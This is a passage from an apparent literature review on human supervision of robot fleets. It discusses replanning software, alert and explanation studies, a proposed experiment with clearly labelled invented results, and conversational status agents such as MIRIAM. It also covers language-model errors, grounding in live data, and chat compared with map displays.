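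An explanation can also come after the supervisor has chosen a remedy. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets one person direct a large fleet without steering individual robots. The operator can add or cancel missions, change their priorities or deadlines, or move robots between them. The software then makes a new plan for the fleet, normally letting tasks already under way continue.

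When commands conflict, HECTOR shows the type of constraint they break and the missions or robots involved. In a simulation with 80 robots, the operator raised the priority of one task and assigned ten robots to another, but there were not enough robots of the right type for both. HECTOR showed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose which command to follow, and the operator chose the urgent task.

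This kind of explanation seems useful because the supervisor gets it while she can still change her mind, and it is about something she has just tried to do. She also has nothing to read when her commands are compatible. The explanation can show that the fleet can't carry out a command, but not that the command is unwise. Letting current tasks continue keeps the fleet stable, but a supervisor who spots a danger would also need a way to stop a robot immediately.

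Wang and colleagues tested the planning software thoroughly but did not measure how well people used it. In the 80-robot simulation, the software took 0.36 seconds on average to make a new plan, and never more than 0.87 seconds. The supervisor would probably need much longer to notice the problem and choose a command.

### Which studies measured action

| Study | What people did | What the researchers varied | What the results measure |
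|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (expertise) | Placed one waypoint per mission | Nothing on the display; they compared levels of experience | Action: timing, waypoint and area explored |
| Jiang and colleagues (help requests) | Helped a real robot during missions | Whether and when it sent alerts | Action: recovery time and area explored |
| Das and colleagues | Diagnosed recorded failures and picked remedies | The explanation | Understanding, and choice of remedy without carrying it out |
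| Verhagen and colleagues | Took over or handed back decisions | The explanation and the robot's autonomy | Action: overrides and victims rescued |

The two studies of robot exploration measured whether people's actions helped, but neither varied the explanations. In the study by Das and colleagues, which did vary them, participants did not have to act. Verhagen and colleagues came closest to testing both, since every group got the same basic message and could take control. But they did not plant faults in the robots that the supervisor needed to catch, or measure the consequences of acting late.

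### An experiment to separate alerts from reasons

A better test would keep the alert the same and vary only whether it includes a reason. Suppose each participant supervises eight simulated hospital robots while also checking photographs, so that she can't watch every robot. She works one session with each of three displays, in random order:

- **No alert:** the map, status table and cameras only.
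- **Alert:** a sound and a highlighted row reading "Robot 4 needs attention".
- **Alert with a reason:** the same sound and row at the same moment, with "a bed is blocking the corridor" added.

Comparing the plain alert with no alert would show the effect of alerting people, and comparing it with the alert that gives a reason would show what the reason adds. An eye tracker could record when participants first look at the robot and how long they then take to give a command. A reason should mainly shorten the time between looking and acting. If it also made people look sooner, the researchers should check whether the extra text had made the alert easier to see.

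The researchers would plant 20 faults in each session, 12 that need help and 8 that clear on their own. They would replay each fault without the participant to confirm which kind it was, much as Jiang and colleagues did with their 40 situations. Some of the reasons given should be wrong, because explanation software makes mistakes, and the researchers should analyse those cases separately. A few extra faults should trigger no alert, to show whether people stop checking the robots when they can rely on alerts.

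Researchers could score the interventions by adapting a scheme from Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*. Helping a robot that needs it counts as a hit, and failing to help it counts as a miss. Helping a robot that would have recovered on its own is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection. Researchers would also have to record how long the supervisor took to intervene and what they did, because a hit can come too late or make things worse.

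They would then need to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is. The results below are invented. In these results, participants always choose the right remedy, and all harm is measured in seconds of robot delay.

| Average per session | Alert | Alert with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robots helped, of 12 that needed it | 11 | 11 |
| Delay before each one got help | 40 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Needless interventions, of 8 possible | 5 | 2 |
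| Total cost if a needless intervention costs 30 seconds | 590 seconds | 610 seconds |
| Total cost if a needless intervention costs 60 seconds | 740 seconds | 670 seconds |

(The totals leave out the one missed robot, which adds the same amount to both.) In this example, showing the reason slows people down but prevents three needless interventions. It is worth showing if a needless intervention does more harm than about 37 seconds of delay. The researchers should therefore decide how heavily to weight delays and errors before they see the results, and base those weights on a particular job, because a ten-second delay matters much more when a drone's battery is failing than when a robot is waiting in a corridor.

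Participants would need to practise with each display first, because the Western Australian experiments suggest that people take time to learn to use a fuller display. Most supervisors see far fewer than 20 faults in a session, so the results would apply best to busy fleets. A company could test what happens when faults are rarer by adding reasons to a random half of its real alerts for several months. It could not replay those faults to find out which robots would have recovered without help, but its supervisors would be working with the long quiet periods that a laboratory can't reproduce.

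## Conversational agents as a source of robot status

After an alert, a supervisor often needs one more fact before she can act, such as whether a robot has enough battery to finish its task. She can look for it on the map and the status table, or ask a conversational agent, software that answers questions about the robots in ordinary language, by text or speech. Many of these agents also send alerts. Asking can save her from searching several panels, but she then depends on the agent to interpret her question correctly and give an accurate, up-to-date answer.

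### How MIRIAM answers a question

MIRIAM, the agent that explained why an underwater vehicle was spiralling, began as a way to ask for status. *MIRIAM* (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that puts a chat window beside SeeTrack, SeeByte's commercial display with a map and a status table. An operator can ask about a vehicle's position, plan, current objective, earlier activities and faults, or when it will finish.

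MIRIAM keeps a database of the mission plan, the vehicle's status messages and automatically written mission reports, and updates it during the mission. A fixed script would not be enough, because the vehicles can change their plans, for example when a sensor detects a new object to inspect.

Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, give the example of an operator who asks "What is the battery level of vehicle0?" and then "What about vehicle1?" MIRIAM handles the second question in four steps:

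1. The parser looks for words and patterns it knows. It recognises "vehicle1" because the name is in the mission plan, so nobody has to add each new vehicle by hand.
2. The question doesn't mention a battery, so the parser takes the topic from the previous question. The result is a formal request for the battery level of vehicle1.
3. The interaction manager, which is a set of rules, decides whether to answer or to ask the operator what she meant. If it can answer, it gets the figure from the database.
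4. A template turns the figure into a sentence, such as "The battery level is 62 percent".

That sentence leaves out the vehicle's name and the time of the reading. The time matters when an underwater link drops out. "Vehicle1 battery: 62% at 10:41" would include both, and the name would let the operator tell if the parser had picked the wrong vehicle.

MIRIAM also sends messages without being asked, for example when a vehicle reaches a survey area, develops a fault or falls below 50% battery. It pins critical alerts so they stay in view. The operator can also set reminders, such as one to have maintenance staff check the battery.

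### Sixteen engineers and one simulated vehicle

Robb and colleagues tested MIRIAM with 16 SeeByte employees who had worked on the original display. Each watched a recording of one vehicle's simulated mission at eight times normal speed and could chat with MIRIAM while watching. The experimenter paused the recording to ask eight questions, such as how far the mission had progressed or whether the battery would last until the recovery point. After each answer, participants said whether they had found it in the chat, on the display or in both.

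On average, participants got 85% of the answers right, or nearly seven out of eight. They used the chat for 6.3 answers and the display for 3.9, with answers from both sources counted twice. Their greater use of the chat is surprising, since they had helped to build the display and had only read a short tutorial about the chat.

People who used the chat for more of their answers also got more of them right. The correlation was 0.72 after the researchers controlled for how strongly each person preferred to think in diagrams and spatial relations. People with a strong preference used the chat less and got fewer answers right. People who used the display more also got fewer answers right, with a correlation of −0.58.

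Robb and colleagues present these results as evidence that adding chat to a display improves situation awareness. But every participant had both, so there were no scores from people using the display alone for comparison. The researchers chose this design because experts are scarce and dividing 16 people into groups would have left very few in each. The correlation could also be due to MIRIAM's failures to understand questions. After such a failure, the participant probably turned to the display with less patience and a higher chance of answering wrong. Heavy use of the display would then go with low scores even if the display was as good a source as the chat. Scores also differed little between people, with a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, which is less than the value of one question.

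The participants also seem to have been free to check the screen before answering, unlike in a standard freeze probe. Their answers therefore showed how well they could find information when asked, not whether they would have noticed a low battery on their own.

MIRIAM gave an appropriate answer to 86.4% of queries that were correctly spelled and within its subject. The figure fell to 84.0% when misspelled queries were included and to 78.8% when queries outside its subject were added too, so about a fifth of all queries did not get an appropriate answer. The failures within its subject happened because the parser did not cover the wording. One participant pointed out that it is hard to rephrase a question once you have one wording in mind.

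Half of the participants praised how easily or quickly they could get information, and one liked being able to confirm what he thought he saw on the display. Another asked what a "general electric fault" was, and MIRIAM could not answer. Two found the messages too many or too long, though the updates arrived at eight times normal speed. Participants gave the combined system a good usability score of about 76 out of 100, but their median satisfaction with the chat itself was only 3 out of 5.

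### One agent for several kinds of robot

In their 2020 paper on mental models, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues describe a later version of MIRIAM that works with drones, ground robots and underwater vehicles. They argue that a remote robot usually appears as a moving dot on a screen, which doesn't show the operator what it can do, so she might try to send a robot without a camera to inspect a fire. MIRIAM can advise her which robots suit the job, given their equipment, their batteries and the operating procedures, and tell her why the others don't. This also teaches her what each robot can do.

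This seems a good use of conversation, because she gets the information just after showing that she needs it. But the paper is a short proposal with no new experiment. It also describes putting MIRIAM into Furhat, a robot head with an animated face, so that it could convey some things by gaze and expression instead of repeating them in words. That may suit a receptionist better than a fleet supervisor, who would have one more thing to look at.

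### Text messages and a synthetic voice

*Can we talk?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an agent's messages work better as speech than as text. The 24 participants, university staff and students, played a game that looked like an air traffic radar. They had to clear each coloured square as it drifted towards the centre, before it arrived or hit another. Everybody played for ten minutes with no messages, ten with text and ten with a synthetic voice. The agent sent about one message a minute, and each text stayed on the screen for as long as the voice would have taken to read it. Participants could not ask the agent anything, so the study tested alerts and advice but not status on request.

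The researchers split the participants into four groups of six, which differed in how much the agent did:

- The person cleared every square by hand.
- The person chose the squares and the agent cleared them.
- The person chose from strategies that the agent suggested.
- The agent did everything and the person supervised, with the option of taking over.

Across all four groups, people cleared 13.7 squares a minute with the voice and 13.3 without messages, an improvement of about 4%, with text in between. The gain is less certain than it looks because the analysis treated each person's ten one-minute scores as separate cases. Self-rated workload did not change significantly. Participants left 70% of the freeze-probe questions blank and scored 8% on average, so Bogg and colleagues disregarded those results.

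In the supervising group, whose task was closest to a fleet supervisor's job, neither kind of message had a significant effect on performance. People mostly did not intervene, with or without messages. They may have been right not to, since the agent followed fixed rules for a simple game and the researchers had not given it any faults to catch.

The effect on advice is more worrying, because a supervisor who is more likely to act on advice when it is spoken will also be more likely to act on bad advice. In the group that chose from suggested strategies, the agent sometimes recommended going for valuable squares first instead of the ones nearest the centre. People followed this riskier advice 53% of the time when they read it and 75% of the time when they heard it. The agent gave it only when every square was well clear of the centre, so the advice was not wrong. The percentages are rough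 because the group had only six people, and some of them may have missed the text while watching the squares.

A possible remedy is to have the voice give its reasons. In the doctoral thesis *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface*, which includes this experiment and two later ones, Bogg (2022) reports that adding reasons to spoken messages prevented excessive trust and unsafe behaviour. This finding calls for caution, because fuller explanations in the Western Australian experiments made people accept more good advice but did not help them reject more bad advice. Bogg also found very low freeze-probe scores in all three studies, and concludes that the quality of people's decisions is a better measure of their awareness. Decisions are worth measuring, but someone who follows good advice may decide well without knowing what is going on.

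### When the agent misreads the supervisor

Supervisors also give information to the agent. In *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface*, Zaroukian, Bakdash and colleagues (2017) had people type in ordinary English what they saw in a simulated surveillance task. The agent translated each report into a structured language that both people and machines could read, and the person accepted or rejected the translation. The agent was right in 92% of cases, but some users accepted wrong translations.

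Zaroukian and colleagues attribute this to automation bias and complacency. Their participants were in an unusually good position to notice the agent's errors, because they had just written the original reports. Some may have found the structured language hard to read, and others may not have read it at all, which would be inattention rather than bias. Whatever the reason, asking people to confirm did not catch every error.

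A fleet supervisor could have the same problem. She types "aisle C is blocked, robot 2 is fine", the agent records that robot 2 is blocked, and she clicks "confirm" because the last dozen entries were correct. At 92% accuracy, the agent records eight reports in 100 incorrectly. If she catches half, four false entries get into the record that her colleagues and the planning software use.

A misread question is harder to catch than a misread report. If a supervisor asks about robot 4 and the agent looks up robot 14, she has no knowledge of her own to check the answer against. An agent should therefore state in every answer which robot and which quantity it looked up.

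### What language models change

A language model can handle most of the wordings that MIRIAM's parser could not, including misspelled ones. It can also combine records that MIRIAM would have reported one by one. A supervisor could ask "Which robots have slowed down since noon, and do they have anything in common?" and learn that three have slowed down and all are on the same wet floor. A rule-based agent could answer that question only if someone had anticipated it.

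People don't always find a robot easier to use when it has a language model. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared a language model with a script in a robot that gave people spoken instructions. Usability ratings did not differ significantly overall, though people felt more confident with the language model. They complained of long delays and inappropriate answers from the language model, and of repetition from the script.

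A more serious drawback is that a language model can make things up. Argenziano, Umili and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, measured how often this happened with a simulated robot that harvests grapes. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a question along with the robot's plan and a formal description of its actions. In 90 tests, they asked what the robot was doing, what it had done or what it would do next. A second copy of GPT-4o broke each answer into separate facts, such as the robot's location, and the researchers compared these with the facts that were true at each point in the plan. They used two measures:

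soundness = true facts in the answer ÷ all facts in the answer

completeness = true facts in the answer ÷ all true facts

Suppose ten facts are true and the answer makes eight claims, seven of them correct. Its soundness is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875 and its completeness is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.

| Question | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing now? | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| What did you do so far? | 0.96 | 0.80 |
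| What are you going to do next? | 0.88 | 0.58 |

Answers about the present contained almost no false statements, but about one in eight statements in answers about the future was wrong. Accuracy fell as answers went further into the past or future. So the model did worst on forecasts, which supervisors need for level 3 of situation awareness and are least able to check.

The low completeness scores may not matter much, because a supervisor who asks what a robot is doing doesn't want a list of everything that is true in the vineyard. But the measure weights all facts equally, so the scores don't distinguish harmless omissions from serious ones, such as leaving out that the robot's box is full.

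The test was easier than real work because the researchers replaced each surprise the planner allowed for, such as unripe grapes, with a fixed outcome before scoring the forecasts. A forecast therefore counted as true if it was consistent with the plan, but a real robot may depart from its plan. Newer models would probably score better. Seven expert farmers also questioned the robot in a simulator. Argenziano and colleagues say the answers matched the earlier results, but don't report whether the farmers understood the robot better or caught any mistakes.

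Conversational agents seem more likely to invent answers when there are more robots. *HMCF* (2025), which describes a group chat between people and several robots, reports that hallucinations appeared as the number of robots and messages grew. The designers addressed this by having people and the software tag the intended robot with an "@" sign. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) notes that language models on their own have trouble tracking a changing situation over a long task and can produce different outputs from the same input.

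An agent can also give an answer that was once correct but is now out of date. If a conversation contains "robot 4 has 62% battery" from an hour ago, the model may repeat that figure unless it gets a newer one. The supervisor can't easily tell that the figure is old, because it still looks plausible.

### Grounding answers in live data

The usual remedy is grounding, which means tying the model's answers to the robots' actual data. The simplest way is to send the model the current data with each question. *SkySim* (2026), a simulator for drone swarms, puts the latest position of every drone into the prompt along with the user's command. Before each question from the user, the software in *When Robots Get Chatty* (Allgeuer, Ali and Wermter, 2024) sends the model only what has changed in the robot's view, such as a new list of the objects on the table in front of it.

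Both methods get harder with a large fleet. Sending everything makes the prompt long, and the model may mix up two robots. If only changes are sent, one lost update leaves the model with the wrong status until the next change. A status agent for 40 robots would do better to look up the figures needed to answer each question, much as MIRIAM does, and use the language model to interpret the question and word the reply.

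The figures also have to be right. Based on defects in its own software, *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) recommends that the component that keeps the mission's state also report its status, because a language model will act on whatever status it is given. Ordinary software should determine whether a drone has finished its route, for example by checking that it has reached the last waypoint, so that the model doesn't have to infer this from the conversation.

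Grounding a language model, for example by giving it a list of what the robots can do, doesn't make it stop when data are missing. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), a language model planned actions for simulated robots. With such a list, 96% of its actions matched real robot skills, compared with 51% without it. The researchers then introduced eight faults, such as a missing position fix. When nothing enforced the rules, the system sent out all eight faulty commands, and six of them made a robot move. In the full version, separate software checked each command and rejected it if there was no valid position, which blocked the missing-position faults in every run.

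These were commands, not answers to a supervisor, but the same design would suit a status agent. If robot 4 has sent no position since 13:58, ordinary software should detect the gap and keep the language model from filling it with a guess. The reply could be "No position from robot 4 since 13:58. It was then in the third-floor corridor." That is more useful than a bare refusal and doesn't present an old position as a current one. When the agent does refuse, it should give the reason. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a drone on the ground that declined a command to flip, citing its low battery and its status.

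Visible sources help the supervisor check an answer. If the agent answers "The corridor is blocked (robot 4's camera, 14:01)", she can open the image. The time and source should come straight from the database, because a model can invent sources as well as facts. Even a correctly sourced answer will be wrong if the robot has misread its sensors. A supervisor who can check an answer may still not do so, as happened with the people who confirmed misread reports.

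### Language models and temporal logic

Some designers limit what the model can get wrong by combining it with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen before, after or at the same time as something else. Argenziano and colleagues used it for instructions. Their example is that the robot must call the support robot immediately after visiting line 1 of the vineyard, and at no other time. In simplified form, the rule reads:

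always (robot at line 1 ⇔ next step: call support robot)

A planner can then find actions that satisfy the rule without using the language model, but a language model still has to translate the instruction into that rule. With the translation software's original examples, the model translated 22% of general instructions correctly. This rose to 88% when the researchers added examples from the vineyard. At that rate, 12 instructions in 100 would give the planner the wrong rule, and the user would have to notice the error in the resulting plan.

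Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, applied the idea to a whole fleet. In their simulated chemical plant, 40 drones and ground robots put out fires, rescued casualties, repaired equipment and contained leaks. The system works as follows:

1. The robots' cameras find something that needs attention, such as a fire.
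2. Rules in temporal logic determine which orders of tasks are allowed, for example rescuing people before dealing with minor fires.
3. A language model, supplied with background knowledge, proposes the steps for each task. For a fire, it might propose fetching water and then spraying it.
4. A scheduling program assigns the steps to robots and revises the assignments as things change.
5. The operator confirms or corrects the plan when an event calls for it.

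The full system completed 96% of its tasks on average, compared with 76% for the best alternative. When the researchers removed the human checks, the plans' rating fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of finished tasks fell from 98 to 57.

Eighteen volunteers, three of them with relevant expertise, also planned missions with the system and by hand. Non-experts took 48 seconds with the system and 101 seconds by hand, and the plans made with the system were better. According to the paper's abstract, the system reduced "physiological stress" by 49%, but in the results section that figure is the reduction in self-rated workload, and stress fell by about 11%.

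In the 11-minute simulation, a single operator made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds, most often to identify or verify things the robots had found. Chen and colleagues describe the operator's input as sparse, but somebody that busy would have little time to talk with a conversational agent. In the trial with real robots, three operators shared eight machines.

The system plans and does not answer status questions. Operators follow progress on a display that shows a diagram of the tasks and the rules that connect them. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured what people understood, or how well they intervened, when they supervised a fleet with the help of a language-model status agent. The closest studies either measured the agent's answers without a supervisor or tested planning. A fairly simple first experiment could give supervisors the same display with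 and without the agent, and include a few deliberately wrong answers from the agent to see who notices.

### Chat compared with displays

Until somebody runs that experiment, the comparison has to rest on how the two work and on scattered results from the older agents.

| | Chat | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow for a single figure, fast for a question that combines many | Fast if the supervisor knows where to look |
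| Overview | Only what she asks about | The whole fleet at once |
| Events she didn't ask about | Needs alerts, which can scroll out of view | Visible if she is looking, and alerts can highlight the robot |
| Record keeping | Keeps questions, answers and times | Usually replaces old values with new ones |
| Several robots | One message at a time, with a risk of mixing robots up | Side by side, but crowded in a large fleet |

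Whether chat is faster than a status table depends on the question. Suppose a supervisor takes ten seconds to type a question and read the reply, and three seconds to find a figure in the table. The table is faster for checking one robot's battery. But if she uses it to find which of ten robots will drop below 20% battery before they finish, she has to compare battery and remaining work for each, which takes 80 seconds at eight seconds per robot. Asking the agent still takes ten seconds, and if it names two robots and she checks both on the display, the total is 26 seconds. However, checking only those two won't show her whether the agent left one out.

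Chat is limited as an overview because a supervisor has to suspect a problem before she can ask about it, whereas a map can show her one she wasn't looking for. Designers of chat agents seem to accept this. MIRIAM has always run beside a map, and *SwarmChat* (2025), which describes a language-model interface for robot swarms, lists a dynamic view of real-time data among the requirements for such an interface.

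Chat is better than a status table at keeping records. A colleague who takes over at midday can scroll back and see that robot 4 reported a fault at 10:15 and what the supervisor did about it. If the agent uses a language model, the colleague could ask for a summary instead, though it might leave out the fault. But old answers stay on the screen next to new ones. A status table shows the latest figure it has, such as 40%, while a chat window may show both an earlier 62% and the newer 40%, and a hurried reader can pick the wrong one.

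With several robots, spoken messages queue. If ten robots each have a four-second message at the same moment, the last one starts 36 seconds late, and the supervisor can't skip ahead as she could with text. Robb and colleagues mention that chat between people has already overloaded operators in military training. A display can highlight ten rows at once, so the supervisor can choose which to deal with first, though she still has to handle them one by one.

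A conversational agent and a map work best when they are linked. One of the SeeByte engineers wanted the map to show the location that MIRIAM gave for the next objective. Robb and colleagues planned to add links in both directions, so that an operator could click on a vehicle to ask about it, and the map would highlight a survey area when it came up in the chat. Clicking would also remove one source of misread questions, because it would specify exactly which vehicle the operator meant.
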